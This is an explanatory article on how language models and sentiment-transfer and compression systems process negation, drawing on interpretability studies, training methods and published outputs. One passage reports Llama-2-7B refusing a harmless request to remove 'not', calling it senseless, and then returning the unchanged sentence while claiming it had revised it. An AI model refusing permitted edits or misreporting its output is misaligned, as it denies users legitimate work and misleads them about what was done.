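1. In the early layers, attention copies information about "not" to the word it negates. By layer 4 of Llama, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the vector at "amphibian" whether "not" came before it.
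2. In the middle layers, around layer 14, attention carries the combined "not Y" to the end of the prompt. Accuracy fell sharply when the group switched off attention there.
3. The vector that arrives raises words that fit "not Y". After "not gas" it raises "solid", and after "not located near the ocean" it raises "inland".
4. The same heads also lower the scores of words related to Y, such as "Europeans" when Y is "Europe".
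5. In later layers, the small networks turn the general idea into specific answers, such as "metal" for something that isn't a gas.

To compare the two mechanisms, Zhou's group converted what attention adds at the end of the prompt into word scores and had another language model mark the relevant words. For more than 80% of the prompts, at least one of the ten most raised words in some middle layer fitted "not Y". Lowered words related to Y appeared for more than 30%. The test is easy to pass, since one matching word in any of nine layers is enough, but it is the same for both mechanisms, so the difference supports the group's view that construction contributes more.

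### Repeating the answer that "not" rules out

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Jongwook Yoon and colleagues tested models on open questions, which are harder than choosing between two given words. They paired questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with negated versions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", using "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". They built 105,048 pairs from six existing test sets on facts, logical reasoning and images. They considered only cases where the model had answered the plain question correctly, and used a judge model to check whether the answer stayed the same under negation. On a sample, the judge model's labels for repeated answers matched the majority view of three human readers 98% of the time.

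The eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna repeated it in 52.0% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 39.7%. When these two models changed their answer, about 95% of the new answers were of the right kind, such as another city.

Models were more likely to repeat their original answer after a prompt was negated if they had given that answer a high probability. Models also tend to give the same few answers to negated prompts, and repetition was more common when the original answer was the model's most common one. For example, a model that usually answers "Paris" when asked which city isn't the capital of a given country will be right about Spain but wrong about France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and test set, models changed their answer less often when their most common answer was also the one to avoid.

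#### How the answer changes

Yoon's group traced the process in Google's Gemma 3 12B, using prompts on which the model did find a suitable new answer:

1. In early layers, attention copies the effect of "not" to the words that name the kind of answer, such as "the capital of".
2. In the middle layers, the effect passes from there to the end of the prompt. It shifts the vector there in nearly the same direction whatever the question.
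3. Heads that fetch the original answer from "Spain" now give that word less weight. Other heads give more weight to "the capital of", which supports cities in general.
4. Some units of the small networks, called neurons, raise the scores of particular favourites, such as "Paris".

Subtracting the average shift from step 2 restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. Resetting five heads and 256 neurons to their values without "not" restored it in 56.3%. The evidence for a single shift is weaker outside the Gemma family. At the layer chosen for the comparison, subtracting the shift left the rate of original answers unchanged at just under 20% in Llama 3.1 8B and raised it only from 1% to 12% in Qwen3.5 9B.

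None of these steps compares the new answer with the old one. The answers the model favours in step 4 are much the same whichever answer it has to avoid. The group contrasts this with accounts of human reading, in which people recall the original answer and use it to decide what to exclude.

When a model repeats its original answer despite the word "not", the same changes occur as in successful cases, but they are weaker. One attention head's weight on words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% in successful cases and from 38% to 17% in failures. Doubling the neurons' response to "not" changed the model's answer in 41% of the failures.

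The group attributes the failures to "not" supplying too small a correction to overturn a confident answer. One of its checks did not support the idea that the attention heads that retrieve such answers simply promote them more strongly. In all four models examined, those heads contributed no more to the original answer in the failures than in the successes.

#### Training for a larger correction

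Yoon's group turned its diagnosis into a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), which teaches a model to exaggerate its own reaction to "not". The model learns to match a target score for each possible first token of the answer:

*target* = *plain* + β × (*negated* − *plain*)

Here *plain* and *negated* are the untrained model's scores for that token after the plain and the negated question. With β = 1, the target matches the model's existing behavior. The group uses the smallest β between 1 and 20 at which some other token outscores the original answer by a margin *m*, which is the original answer's lead over the runner-up on the plain question. A more confident answer therefore needs a larger correction.

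Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 on the plain question, so *m* = 4. On the negated question, they score 8 and 7. Adding "not" has lowered the score for "Madrid" by 2 and raised the score for "Paris" by 1, but "Madrid" still leads. Scaling both changes by β = 8/3 gives targets of 10 − 2 × 8/3 = 4.67 for "Madrid" and 6 + 8/3 = 8.67 for "Paris", which puts "Paris" ahead by exactly 4. If "Madrid" had led by only 8 to 7 on the plain question, the same changes would have put "Paris" ahead by 8 to 6. That lead of 2 already exceeds the margin of 1, so β would stay at 1.

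Another training term penalizes any change in the answers to plain questions. The group trained Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 pairs from one test set of factual questions and compared ALiT with three standard methods. The table gives results on the other five test sets, in percent. Diversity is the share of answers other than the most frequent one, and general ability is the average score on four standard tests.

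| Training | Answer changed | New answer of the right kind | Diversity | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 97 | 80 | 78 |
| ALiT | 85 | 98 | 76 | 78 |
| Teach a substitute answer | 87 | 99 | 39 | 77 |
| Penalize the original answer | 89 | 58 | 84 | 78 |
| Prefer the substitute to the original | 99 | 53 | 84 | 77 |

Penalizing the original answer stopped most of the repetition, but more than 40% of the new answers were the wrong type. Training the model to give a substitute answer kept the type right but left it with only a few different replies. ALiT largely avoided both problems.

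ALiT helped less when the answer to avoid was also the favourite. The rate of changed answers rose from 34% to 40% on those questions and from 53% to 67% on the rest. Both final figures are lower than ALiT's overall rates of 97% on the training topic and 85% elsewhere. That is impossible if all the figures weight the questions in the same way, so only the direction of the change is informative.

### Carrying "not" into another language

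Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, studied six open models that translated between English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. On 216 sentences in affirmative and negated versions, the models preserved polarity (whether a sentence is affirmative or negated) in at least 97% of translations from English and 93% of those into English. They did only slightly worse on negated sentences than on affirmative ones.

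To find where the models represent negation, the group wrote pairs such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight" and "We will finish the chapter tonight". It recorded the vector at the verb in one layer and averaged the differences over *N* = 150 pairs:

*d* = (1/*N*) × Σ (*h*ₙₑ𝓰 − *h*ₚₒₛ)

Here *h*ₙₑ𝓰 is the vector in the negated sentence and *h*ₚₒₛ the vector in its affirmative twin. Chapters, evenings and everything else that the two sentences share cancel out, and what remains is a direction that stands for negation. While the model translates a new sentence, the group changes the vectors of that sentence in the same layer:

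*h*′ = *h* + α × *d*

A positive α should add a negation to the translation, and a negative α should remove one. The group measured this with a flip rate:

*flip rate* = (translations reversed with everything else intact) / (sentences whose untouched translation had the right polarity)

"Everything else intact" means the output is in the requested language, isn't garbled, and still describes the same event. Human readers agreed with the automatic scoring on 96.5% of the short sentences they checked.

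Gemma 3 4B and 12B and Qwen3.5 9B had flip rates above 80% in all four languages, for both adding and removing a negation. The lowest rate for any model was 60%, for adding a negation to French sentences with Qwen3 4B. Random vectors of the same length never added a negation and removed one at most 8% of the time. The direction from English sentences also worked on the other three languages, which mark negation quite differently, and on Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which were not used to find it.

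The direction also affects negation expressed without the word "not". Models sometimes translated a negated Chinese sentence with an opposite, as in "We are unwilling to participate in the discussion". Subtracting the direction changed this to "We want to participate in the discussion", and it reversed the meaning in 68% of the 44 such cases. In Gemma 3 4B, the group found a single internal feature, active mainly at negation words, that was enough to reverse at least 91% of the translations.

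The group used strong interventions, with values of α from 2 to 6, which moved the vectors at least twice as far as a real "not" does on average. The results show that one direction is enough to control the polarity of a translation, but a model may also use other mechanisms when nobody intervenes. They also show that only a small internal change separates a faithful translation from a fluent one that states the opposite.

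### Why the same models pass one test and fail another

Yoon's and Nguyen's experiments both included Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama repeated its original answer to 71% of the negated questions, yet kept the polarity of more than 90% of sentences when translating. A general inability to process "not" can't explain this difference.

The task more likely explains why models handle "not" well in some cases and badly in others. A model that translates "He is not happy with the price" has to carry over both "not" and "happy", so the associations of "happy" do no harm. A model that completes "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" has to name some other kind of animal, even though the word "amphibian" makes amphibians more likely answers. Labelling the sentiment of "The staff was not friendly" is closer to the completion, because "friendly" makes the wrong label more likely.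 Shortening that sentence is closer to translation, because "friendly" can stay in the output.

The translation results may also overstate the models' ability, because Nguyen's group kept only sentences whose negation was clearly preserved in all four languages. It discarded those with verbs such as "think" and "believe", which allow negation raising. The models may also do better at translation because ordinary text contains many translated negations and very few questions about what is not a capital.

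#### Is it a fair question?

"What is not the capital of Spain?" is such an odd question that a person might assume a slip of the tongue and answer "Madrid", and a model trained to be helpful could do the same. The link between confidence and repetition fits this explanation, since a model should be more likely to answer the intended question when that question is clearer. Yoon's group removed 17% of its questions after checking grammar, ambiguity and scope, but told the judge not to mark questions down for sounding unnatural. It compared the models with published accounts of how people process negation, rather than with people's answers to the same questions. The Spain question is ambiguous in a similar way to the "Is it not correct that…?" questions in the benchmark by Hasan and colleagues.

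Odd prompts can't explain every failure, because the models in Zhou's study also failed on "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", which is a natural way to begin a sentence. But those were small base models, and nobody can tell from the published figures how many of Claude Sonnet 5's repeated answers were misreadings rather than charitable readings.

Results on a test with clearer instructions suggest that Claude Sonnet 5 can follow "not" very precisely. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) gave models small rulebooks with lines such as "proposition x is true if proposition y is not true", and told them how to interpret "not", which left no room for a charitable reading. Under one interpretation, "not y" holds whenever the rules fail to prove y. Under another, a proposition caught in a circle of negations is neither true nor false. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol,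 which is from the same model family as Luna, got every item right under all four interpretations, while three open models scored between 31% and 74%.

#### Two accounts of the same failure

Zhou's and Yoon's groups agree that the effect of "not" reaches the end of the prompt through other words, and that it both weakens the original answer and strengthens alternatives. They disagree about the cause of errors. According to Zhou's group, the model processes the negation correctly, but a separate shortcut then outweighs the result. According to Yoon's group, the correction is too weak and favours a particular answer that may be wrong.

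The two accounts may partly describe the same heads. If a head keeps retrieving "Madrid" from "Spain" under negation, researchers who switch it off would see a shortcut, while researchers who measure how much its weight has dropped would see insufficient suppression. The groups used different interventions on different models, so their results can't show whether the heads are the same.

The prompts may also explain why Zhou's group found vectors that fit the negated phrase, such as "inland" for "not located near the ocean", while Yoon's group found vectors for words the model favours in general. "Not near the ocean" has a natural opposite, but "not the capital of Spain" doesn't. "Not friendly" is closer to the first phrase, so models might form a fitting vector for it too, though neither group tested sentiment phrases.

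#### Choosing a label

The recent study closest to classification tests logical inference. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave models a statement such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and a claim such as "John visited PlaceA", and asked them to label the claim true, false or impossible to determine. Qwen3-8B was almost perfect when the statement and the claim described the same event, whichever contained the negation. In a harder version with three statements, only one of them relevant, it was right 98.9% of the time. Adding or removing "did not" in an irrelevant statement left its label unchanged in 98.9% of cases, which is how a classifier should treat an irrelevant negation.

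The group found one part of the model's internal vector that tracks whether the statement and the claim describe the same event, and another that tracks whether their polarities agree. When the two sentences described the same event, replacing the polarity part with its opposite reversed the label more than 99% of the time. The group had found this part using only "did not", but the replacement worked equally well for "never" and "failed to".

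Four of seven open models of similar size, however, labelled fewer than 60% of the claims correctly when the statement and claim described different events. These four often failed to recognise that a negation was irrelevant. Natural text was also harder than the invented sentences about John. On 620 examples from an existing inference dataset, Qwen3-8B labelled 80% correctly and Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, labelled 55% correctly. The examples came in groups of four that combined affirmative and negated versions of the same two sentences, and Qwen3-8B got all four right in only 55% of the groups.

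## How editors that are asked to flip sentiment fail on negation

In "The staff was not friendly", the complaint depends on both "not" and "friendly". An editor can make the sentence positive by removing "not" or by replacing "friendly" with a word like "rude", but if it does both, the sentence stays negative.

| Edit | Result | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "not" | The staff was friendly | Positive |
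| Replace "friendly" with its opposite | The staff was not rude | Mildly positive |
| Do both | The staff was rude | Negative |
| Replace "friendly" with stronger praise | The staff was not wonderful | Negative |
| Replace "not friendly" as a unit | The staff was wonderful | Positive |

When an editor is asked to turn a complaint into praise, "The staff was rude" and "The staff was not wonderful" are both failures. A system that has learned only to put positive words into complaints can easily produce the second.

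Before large language models, most sentiment-transfer systems had to learn the task without paired examples, because reviewers don't write the same review once as praise and once as a complaint. Developers had a set of positive sentences and an unrelated set of negative ones, labeled by the reviews' ratings, and needed some way to separate a sentence's sentiment from its subject matter.

### Delete, Retrieve, Generate

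Li, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, relied on the observation that a few phrases usually carry the sentiment. These phrases are the attribute markers. Their best system, Delete-and-Retrieve, would turn "The chicken was bland" into praise as follows:

1. **Delete.** It removes every negative marker, here "bland". It treats the remaining words, "The chicken was", as the content.
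2. **Retrieve.** It searches the positive reviews for a sentence with similar content, such as "The chicken was delicious", and takes the positive marker from it.
3. **Generate.** A recurrent network reads the content and the new marker and writes a sentence from them.

The group also built three simpler systems. One puts the retrieved markers directly into the gaps, one skips retrieval, and one returns the retrieved sentence unchanged.

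The network learns the last step by rebuilding ordinary reviews from their own content and markers. To keep it from merely stitching the two together, the researchers occasionally swapped a marker for a similar one, such as "very rude" for "was very rude". This training teaches the network to reproduce the content words but never requires it to flip a sentence, so the network is never penalized for keeping a "not" that undoes the new marker.

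The outcome therefore depends on which words the first step deletes. The system scores every phrase of up to four words by its salience. For a negative marker, this is

*salience* = (*N* + λ) / (*P* + λ),

where *N* is the number of times the phrase occurs in negative sentences and *P* the number of times it occurs in positive ones. The constant λ, set to 1, prevents division by zero and holds down the scores of rare phrases. On Yelp reviews, a phrase counts as a marker if its salience is above 15. When the source sentence is positive, *N* and *P* change places.

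The counts in this example are invented:

| Phrase | In negative sentences | In positive sentences | Salience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 9,000 | 3,000 | 3.0 | Stays |
| delicious | 200 | 6,000 | 0.03 | Stays |
| not delicious | 40 | 1 | 20.5 | Deleted |
| not particularly delicious | 3 | 0 | 4.0 | Stays |

"Not" is three times as common in complaints as in positive text, but that is far below the threshold for a negative marker. "Delicious" is a positive marker, so the system does not delete it from a negative sentence. The system handles "The chicken was not delicious" correctly only because "not delicious" is frequent enough to be a negative marker itself.

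"Not particularly delicious" is just as clearly a complaint, but it is too rare to count as a marker. If the shorter phrases inside it, such as "not particularly", also fall below the threshold of 15, the editor deletes only "bland" from "The chicken was bland and not particularly delicious". The result might be "The chicken was tender and not particularly delicious", which contradicts itself. If the sentence contains no other marker, nothing is deleted, and the version that only fills gaps returns the complaint unchanged.

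The threshold rules out many negated phrases. A phrase that never occurs in positive sentences must occur at least 15 times in negative ones, and a single positive occurrence raises the minimum to 30. The formula also compares raw counts, although the Yelp training set has 270,000 positive sentences and only 180,000 negative ones. A negative marker must therefore be about 22.5 times as common per sentence in negative sentences as in positive ones, while a positive marker needs to be only 10 times as common in positive sentences. The roughly twofold difference that Aithal and Tan found for negations in restaurant reviews is far too small for "not" alone to pass.

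Lowering the threshold fixes some errors but causes others. At 3.5, the system in the example would delete "not particularly delicious" as a unit, which gives a good result. But it would also delete every other phrase that occurs three times in complaints and never in praise, whatever the phrase means. Below 3, it would delete "not" itself, even from "We did not book". Li and colleagues, who could change the threshold after training, found a clear trade-off between reaching the target sentiment and keeping the content.

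### What people do with the same sentences

The group paid crowd workers to flip the sentiment of the test sentences by hand. The workers changed an average of 72% of the words that the system had marked as carrying sentiment on Yelp, but only 54% on Amazon product reviews. To find out why they kept the rest, the group read 50 Yelp cases in which a worker had kept a marked word or changed a content word. Of the marked words they kept, 84% did carry sentiment, but the workers had changed the words around them, for example turning "don't like" into "like" and "below average" into "above average".

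People sometimes remove the negation and keep the sentiment word, an edit that the system's design doesn't favour. The sample is small, and the 84% includes changes other than negation, so that figure doesn't measure how often people make this edit.

The system reverses "don't like" by treating it as one marker. Li and colleagues point out that "love" and "don't like" occur in similar contexts, as in "i love this place" and "i don't like this place", so a program can swap one for the other. This works whenever the marker includes both the cue and the word it negates. The system can also add negations this way, as when Delete-and-Retrieve turned "i would definitely recommend this for a cute case" into "i would not recommend this for a cute case". Adding a negation is probably easier than removing one, because one common phrase like "not recommend" is enough, whereas reviewers can negate praise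 in many ways.

Crowd workers also rated 400 outputs of each system per dataset from 1 to 5 for grammar, content and target sentiment. An output counted as a success if it got at least 4 on all three. On Yelp, Delete-and-Retrieve succeeded on 29% of sentences, against 14% for the best earlier system and 75% for the human edits. On Amazon reviews, the figures were 29%, 11% and 44%. Negation accounts for an unknown part of the gap between Delete-and-Retrieve and the human edits. Delete-and-Retrieve's average Yelp rating was higher for sentiment (4.0) than for content (3.7) or grammar (3.3), which means many outputs must have failed for reasons unrelated to a failure to reverse the sentiment.

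### Failures in published outputs

The chicken example follows from the formula, but published outputs show similar errors. In *Balancing the Style-Content Trade-Off in Sentiment Transfer Using Polarity-Aware Denoising*, Mukherjee, Kasner and Dušek (2023) compare several systems, including their own, on product reviews. *Stable Style Transformer* (Lee, 2020) and *MSSRNet* (2023) include similar comparisons.

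| Task | Source | Output | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make positive | nothing truly interesting happens in this book | (unchanged) | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Make positive | chevy chase is dull and amazingly unfunny | chevy chase and amazingly bad | *MSSRNet* |
| Make negative | best fit for my baby: this product is wonderful | not good for my baby: this product is great | Mukherjee and colleagues |
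| Make negative | these two women are professionals | i wouldn't like these two women are professionals | Lee |

The first two outputs come from Li's system and the last from a version of it without retrieval. The output about the baby product comes from Mukherjee's own system, which added a negation to one half of the sentence and left praise in the other.

"Nothing truly interesting" closely resembles the chicken example, because its only strong sentiment word is positive and its negation cue is common. Another system in the same comparison wrote "haha truly interesting happens in this book", which removes the cue but isn't a sentence. "Unfunny" is a single word, so a system can't accidentally delete half of it. Of the eight systems that *MSSRNet* compares on the sentence containing "unfunny", only two still criticized the comedian, Delete-and-Retrieve and one that copied the input.

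*Mask and Infill* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) contains a less clear case. The source is "it's not much like an actual irish pub, which is depressing", and eight of ten systems kept a "not". Delete-and-Retrieve changed the ending to "which is my favorite", which makes little sense. An early version of Wu's system ended with "which is quite nice", which reads as a complete reversal, since the writer is now pleased that the place isn't like an Irish pub. The human editor changed the fact instead and wrote "It's like an actual irish pub." The task's usual definition doesn't settle whether that fact is content the editor must preserve.

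Researchers choose such examples to illustrate differences between systems, often in favor of their own. The examples show that these errors occur, but not how often.

Such errors could persist partly because word swaps are enough for most of the data. In *Rethinking Text Attribute Transfer*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2019) looked for pivot words, words that occur mostly in sentences of one sentiment. A program that only counts positive and negative pivots classified 88.0% of Yelp validation sentences correctly, compared with 92.9% for a convolutional network.

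Fu's group then compared the inputs and outputs of two earlier transfer systems. One changed 1.66 words on average in a Yelp sentence of about nine, and 91% of those were pivots. In three quarters of its outputs, the rest of the sentence was identical to the source.

Word swaps can succeed on negation if the system swaps the cue. "But not worth", followed by a price, became "but consistently worth incredible bucks", which is odd but positive. "Never" was also a negative pivot. But "i am not exaggerating", a sentence from a negative review, contains no pivot, so a system that looks for pivots has nothing to change.

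### Choosing what to delete in context

Salience gives a phrase the same score wherever it appears. Later systems instead use a trained sentiment classifier to identify which words matter in each sentence.

#### Attention weights

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Unpaired Sentiment-to-Sentiment Translation*, trained a classifier with an attention step and initially taught their system to delete every word whose attention weight is above the sentence's average. In "The staff was not friendly", the average is 0.2. If "friendly" gets 0.45 and "not" gets 0.25, both go and the system can write "The staff was wonderful". If "not" gets only 0.15, it stays behind, and a positive word in the gap produces another complaint. (These weights are invented.)

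Wu and colleagues noticed that the attention method tends to pick isolated words, while the salience method picks longer phrases. Salience also produces false markers, such as "he did a", which scored 26.0 as a positive marker on Yelp although it expresses no sentiment. Their combined method multiplies each phrase's salience by a classifier's estimate of the probability that the phrase is a real marker. If this finds no marker in a sentence, or leaves fewer than five words of content, the system uses attention weights instead. On Yelp, human raters gave the combined method 4.0 out of 5 for content, against 3.8 for attention and 3.2 for salience. For target sentiment, the combined method and attention tied at 4.4, and salience got 4.2.

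Sudhakar, Upadhyay and Maheswaran (2019), in *Transforming Delete, Retrieve, Generate Approach for Controlled Text Style Transfer*, took the weights from a BERT classifier. BERT has many attention heads, so the group had to find a useful one:

1. For each head, delete the words to which it gives the most weight when BERT gathers information for its label.
2. Run the classifier on what remains and record how strongly it still favours the original sentiment.
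3. Keep the head whose deletions weaken the original sentiment most, averaged over a validation set.

Crowd workers checked the deletions in 200 test sentences. The chosen head removed all the sentiment words in 89% of sentences, compared with 67% for Li's method. It wrongly removed other words in 12% of sentences, compared with more than 29% for Li's method. This is the best evidence that context helps, though the group did not report negated sentences separately. The head-based method also deletes a fixed share of each sentence, so in a short one it may delete "friendly" but leave "not".

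#### Classifier probabilities

Lee objected that nobody knows whether a word's attention weight is proportional to its effect on the sentiment. *Stable Style Transformer* measures the effect by deletion, much like the erasure method for explaining a classifier's label:

*importance* = *p*(whole sentence) − *p*(sentence without the word),

where *p* is the classifier's probability for the original sentiment. The system deletes the most important word, recalculates and continues until *p* falls below a cutoff, such as 0.7, or too little of the sentence remains.

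Suppose a classifier gives "The staff was not friendly" a 90% chance of being negative.

1. Without "not", the chance falls to 5%, so the importance of "not" is 0.85.
2. Without "friendly", it falls to 70%, so the importance of "friendly" is 0.20.
3. The system deletes "not". The chance is now below the cutoff, so it stops.

Deleting "not" leaves "The staff was friendly", just as deleting "don't" turns "don't like" into "like". Attention weights can't single out "not" for deletion because they indicate how much the classifier draws on a word, but not whether the word counts for or against the label.

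This advantage depends on the classifier handling negation correctly, because its errors lead to wrong edits. A classifier that ignores negation gives the sentence perhaps a 5% chance of being negative. That is already below the cutoff, so the system deletes nothing and the complaint remains. A classifier that treats any "not" as a sign of a complaint might delete the one in "We did not book, and the food was bad", which changes a fact and leaves the criticism.

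Neither Lee nor Sudhakar's group tested negation separately, so their results don't show which method handles "not" better. Over all Yelp test sentences, a sentiment classifier classified 86.1% of the outputs of Sudhakar's best system as having the target sentiment, compared with 79.5% for Lee's. But the systems also generate text differently, since only Sudhakar's starts from a pretrained language model.

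#### What happens after the deletion

A system can find a negation and still fail to remove it. Wu's system hides the marked words and has BERT fill the same positions, so it has to put something where "not" was. Its final version turned "not much like" into "pretty much like", so it must have hidden "not", because the system keeps every word it doesn't hide. The early version that wrote "which is quite nice" probably hid the same word and then put it back, since the only difference was that it wasn't trained against a sentiment classifier. That training raised the share of Yelp outputs that a classifier accepted from 43.5% to 97.3%.

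The editor in *LEWIS* (Reid and Zhong, 2021) can insert, replace or delete words, and it can change several separate parts of a sentence at once. It outperformed editors limited to a single stretch of text. Deletion matters for negation because the best edit may be just to delete a word, and changing separate parts matters because the negation cue may be several words away from the word it negates.

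The order of the edits also matters. *A Hierarchical Reinforced Sequence Operation Method for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2019) describes a system that edits one place at a time and learned to add or remove negations without labelled examples of doing so. After replacing a word, it shields the surrounding words from further changes, so it may leave a second sentiment word unchanged and the transfer incomplete. By the same logic, replacing "friendly" first could prevent the system from editing a nearby "not". When the system begins with a deletion, it doesn't shield the neighbouring words and works well.

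### Rewriting from a vector

Other systems use an encoder network to compress the whole sentence into one vector, instead of using deletion. A decoder network then writes a new sentence from that vector and the desired sentiment. To remove the original sentiment from the vector, developers train another network, the discriminator, to predict that sentiment from the vector, and train the encoder to make the discriminator fail.

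These systems write every word anew, so they don't have to carry a leftover "not" into the output, but they may also lose all of the original content. Xu and colleagues give the example of "The food is delicious", which came out as "What a bad movie". One of the vector-based systems in Mukherjee's comparison turned "nothing truly interesting happens in this book" into "very good for the best", which is positive but no longer mentions the book.

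The losses have several causes. Lee points out that a fixed-length vector has limited room, however long the sentence is. The vector also mixes sentiment and subject matter in the same numbers. "Delicious", for example, is praise but also shows that the subject is food, so removing the praise tends to remove the topic. The decoder then produces common sentences with the right sentiment.

Editors that keep more of the sentence can fail to change its sentiment. Li and colleagues found that one vector-based system nearly always returned a paraphrase of its input. Its outputs scored 3.7 out of 5 for content but only 2.1 for target sentiment. They also observed that an encoder can often fool the discriminator without removing the sentiment.

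In Mukherjee's study, five annotators rated 100 sentences per system. The system that wrote "very good for the best" got 3.95 out of 5 for sentiment but only 1.19 for content. Li's system got 3.35 for sentiment and 2.30 for content.

Mukherjee's group tried to combine the two approaches. During training, their system deletes or hides words in the input, including words from a sentiment dictionary, and learns to restore them. It has a separate decoder for each sentiment. Its two best versions scored 3.94 and 3.99 for sentiment and 2.61 and 2.56 for content, beating Li's system on both but still losing much of the meaning.

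*Style Transformer* (2019) does not try to separate sentiment from content. It reported better content preservation than earlier systems. Its model changed only "worst" to "best" in "the service is among the worst i have encountered", while Delete-and-Retrieve turned that clause into "the service is among great and service among".

### Telling a language model to reverse a sentence

A user can tell a large language model what to change, so the model needs neither a list of markers nor two sets of reviews, but it can still fail to make the change. Rezaei and Blanco, who fell back on rules to reverse their Wikipedia sentences, show some of their failed attempts with language models in an appendix, though those models are now several generations old.

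Researchers gave Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model from 2023, the sentence "Large amounts of heat are wasted when the boiler is not insulated". Asked to remove "not", the model replied that the request made no sense. Asked to remove any negation, it replied that heat is always conserved and offered a sentence about the benefits of insulation. Asked only to remove the negation cues and fix the grammar, it returned the original sentence word for word, describing it as a revision without negation.

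ChatGPT did better but also failed at times. When asked to remove "n't" from a sentence about a system that skips words it "can't identify", it wrote "cannot identify". This follows the instruction literally, since "n't" is gone. But ChatGPT also wrote "cannot" when asked to remove any negation cues, and "cannot" is itself a negation cue.

Rezaei and Blanco suspect that training models to be truthful makes them refuse to write false statements. This fits Llama's replies, since it would be false to say that an insulated boiler wastes large amounts of heat. Such training would matter less for reviews, because "The staff was friendly" doesn't contradict general knowledge. The suspicion doesn't explain "cannot identify", where the reversed sentence would be strange but not plainly contrary to known fact. The appendix gives only examples, so it can't show how often either model failed.

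An editor can also fail by making too many changes. In *Generating Diverse Negations from Affirmative Sentences*, Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki (2024) trained a GPT-2 model to produce negated versions of affirmative sentences. Given "Everybody loves the coffee in London", it produced "Nobody loves the coffee in London" but also "Nobody hates the coffee in London". The second output replaces both "Everybody" and "loves", so the two reversals cancel and the sentence is still favourable to the coffee. A check that only looks for a negation cue, such as "Nobody", would accept it.

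They also had a Llama-2 chat model write pairs of sentences that contained opposite words, such as "attainable" and "unattainable", and otherwise differed as little as possible. Some pairs were good, such as one about "pure" and "impure" water. In other cases the model rewrote the sentence, so that an employee who "quickly connected with his colleagues" became one who "struggled to connect with his colleagues due to his shyness", which reversed the meaning but also added a reason that was not in the original. The two researchers had to read the pairs and discard the unsuitable ones.

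Results for newer models come from related tasks. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, models often repeated their original answer when a question was negated, but they were responding to a "not" already in the question. A model instructed to reverse a sentence is told what change to make and given the whole sentence. The translation experiments by Nguyen's group are closer to this task because the models wrote reversed sentences. But the researchers caused the reversals by changing the models' internal vectors rather than by instructing them, so the experiments don't show how reliably the models would reverse a sentence on request.

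## How rewriting that should keep the meaning reverses it

A shorter, simpler or politer version of a complaint should still be a complaint. A text editor can break this rule in three ways, shown here with "The staff was not friendly".

| Route | Request | Faulty output |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a cue | Shorten the sentence | The staff was friendly |
| Replacing a word with one of opposite sense | Use simpler words | The staff was not rude |
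| Drifting towards the tone of the training data | Make it politer | The staff was lovely |

All three outputs are fluent, so a reader who hasn't seen the original has no reason to doubt them.

### Deleting a cue

Sentence compression shortens a sentence by leaving words out and changing nothing else. Niu, Xiong and Socher (2019), in *Deleter*, describe a system that does this without any training examples of shortened sentences. It uses BERT's ability to predict hidden words:

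1. BERT hides each word of the sentence in turn and estimates how probable that word is, given the words on both sides.
2. The system combines the probabilities into one score, which is lower for a more natural sentence.
3. It tries each possible deletion of one word and picks the one with the lowest score. If every such deletion raises the score too much, it tries deleting two words at once, and then three.
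4. It repeats this on the shortened sentence until no deletion stays within the limit.

The score for a sentence that originally had *N* words is

*score* = exp(−(1/*N*) × [Σ log *p*(kept words) + Σ log *p*(deleted words)]).

The probabilities of the kept words come from the shortened sentence, and those of the deleted words from the original. Without the deleted words in the sum, the system would prefer to remove rare words, simply because they are improbable. (The published formula omits the division by *N*, but the group calls the score an average, and its scores of 5 to 9 for whole sentences are possible only with the division.)

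The formula has no specific penalty for deleting "not". The first word deleted contributes the same amount to the score before and after its deletion, because its probability comes from the original sentence both times. The score therefore changes only if the remaining words fit together better or worse than before.

Suppose BERT gives the words of "The staff was not friendly" the probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. If "not" goes, "friendly" becomes a little easier to predict and rises to 0.15. If "friendly" goes, the sentence breaks off, and the four remaining words fall to 0.5, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.02. (These numbers are invented, and the example ignores a small adjustment for length.)

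| Deleted word | Remaining sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | The staff was not friendly | 5.07 |
| not | The staff was friendly | 4.67 |
| friendly | The staff was not | 10.00 |

The system lets the score grow by a factor of at most 1 + 0.04 × log *N*, which here means up to 5.39. Deleting "friendly" pushes the score far over that limit, while deleting "not" improves the score. English forms "was not friendly" by adding "not" to a sentence that is already complete, so deleting "not" leaves a complete sentence.

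Deletion is less likely to reverse the meaning of sentences with other negation cues. Deleting "without" from "The room came without towels" leaves an ungrammatical sentence, and a system that deletes only whole words can't turn "unfriendly" into "friendly".

Niu and colleagues acknowledge that their system "would readily delete negation words" and give the example of "i do not love NLP" becoming "i do love NLP". They also asked people to rate 150 of its compressions alongside those of two human annotators, on a scale from 1 to 5. The system came within 0.13 points of the weaker annotator for readability but was 0.26 points behind for informativeness. The group had expected this because the system accounts for grammar but not meaning. However, the ratings cover every kind of lost content, and the group did not count how many negations its system dropped.

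Deleting a negation cue doesn't always reverse a sentence's meaning. Google's sentence-compression dataset, which has 200,000 training examples, derives its shortened sentences from news headlines. One of its sentences says that McDonald's is teaching its employees to say "no" to fast food. The shortened version, "mcdonalds is teaching to say to fast food", makes no sense because "say" has lost its object, so a reader would notice the error. Deletions that leave a grammatical sentence are more dangerous because they are harder to notice and score better for naturalness.

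### Replacing a word with its opposite

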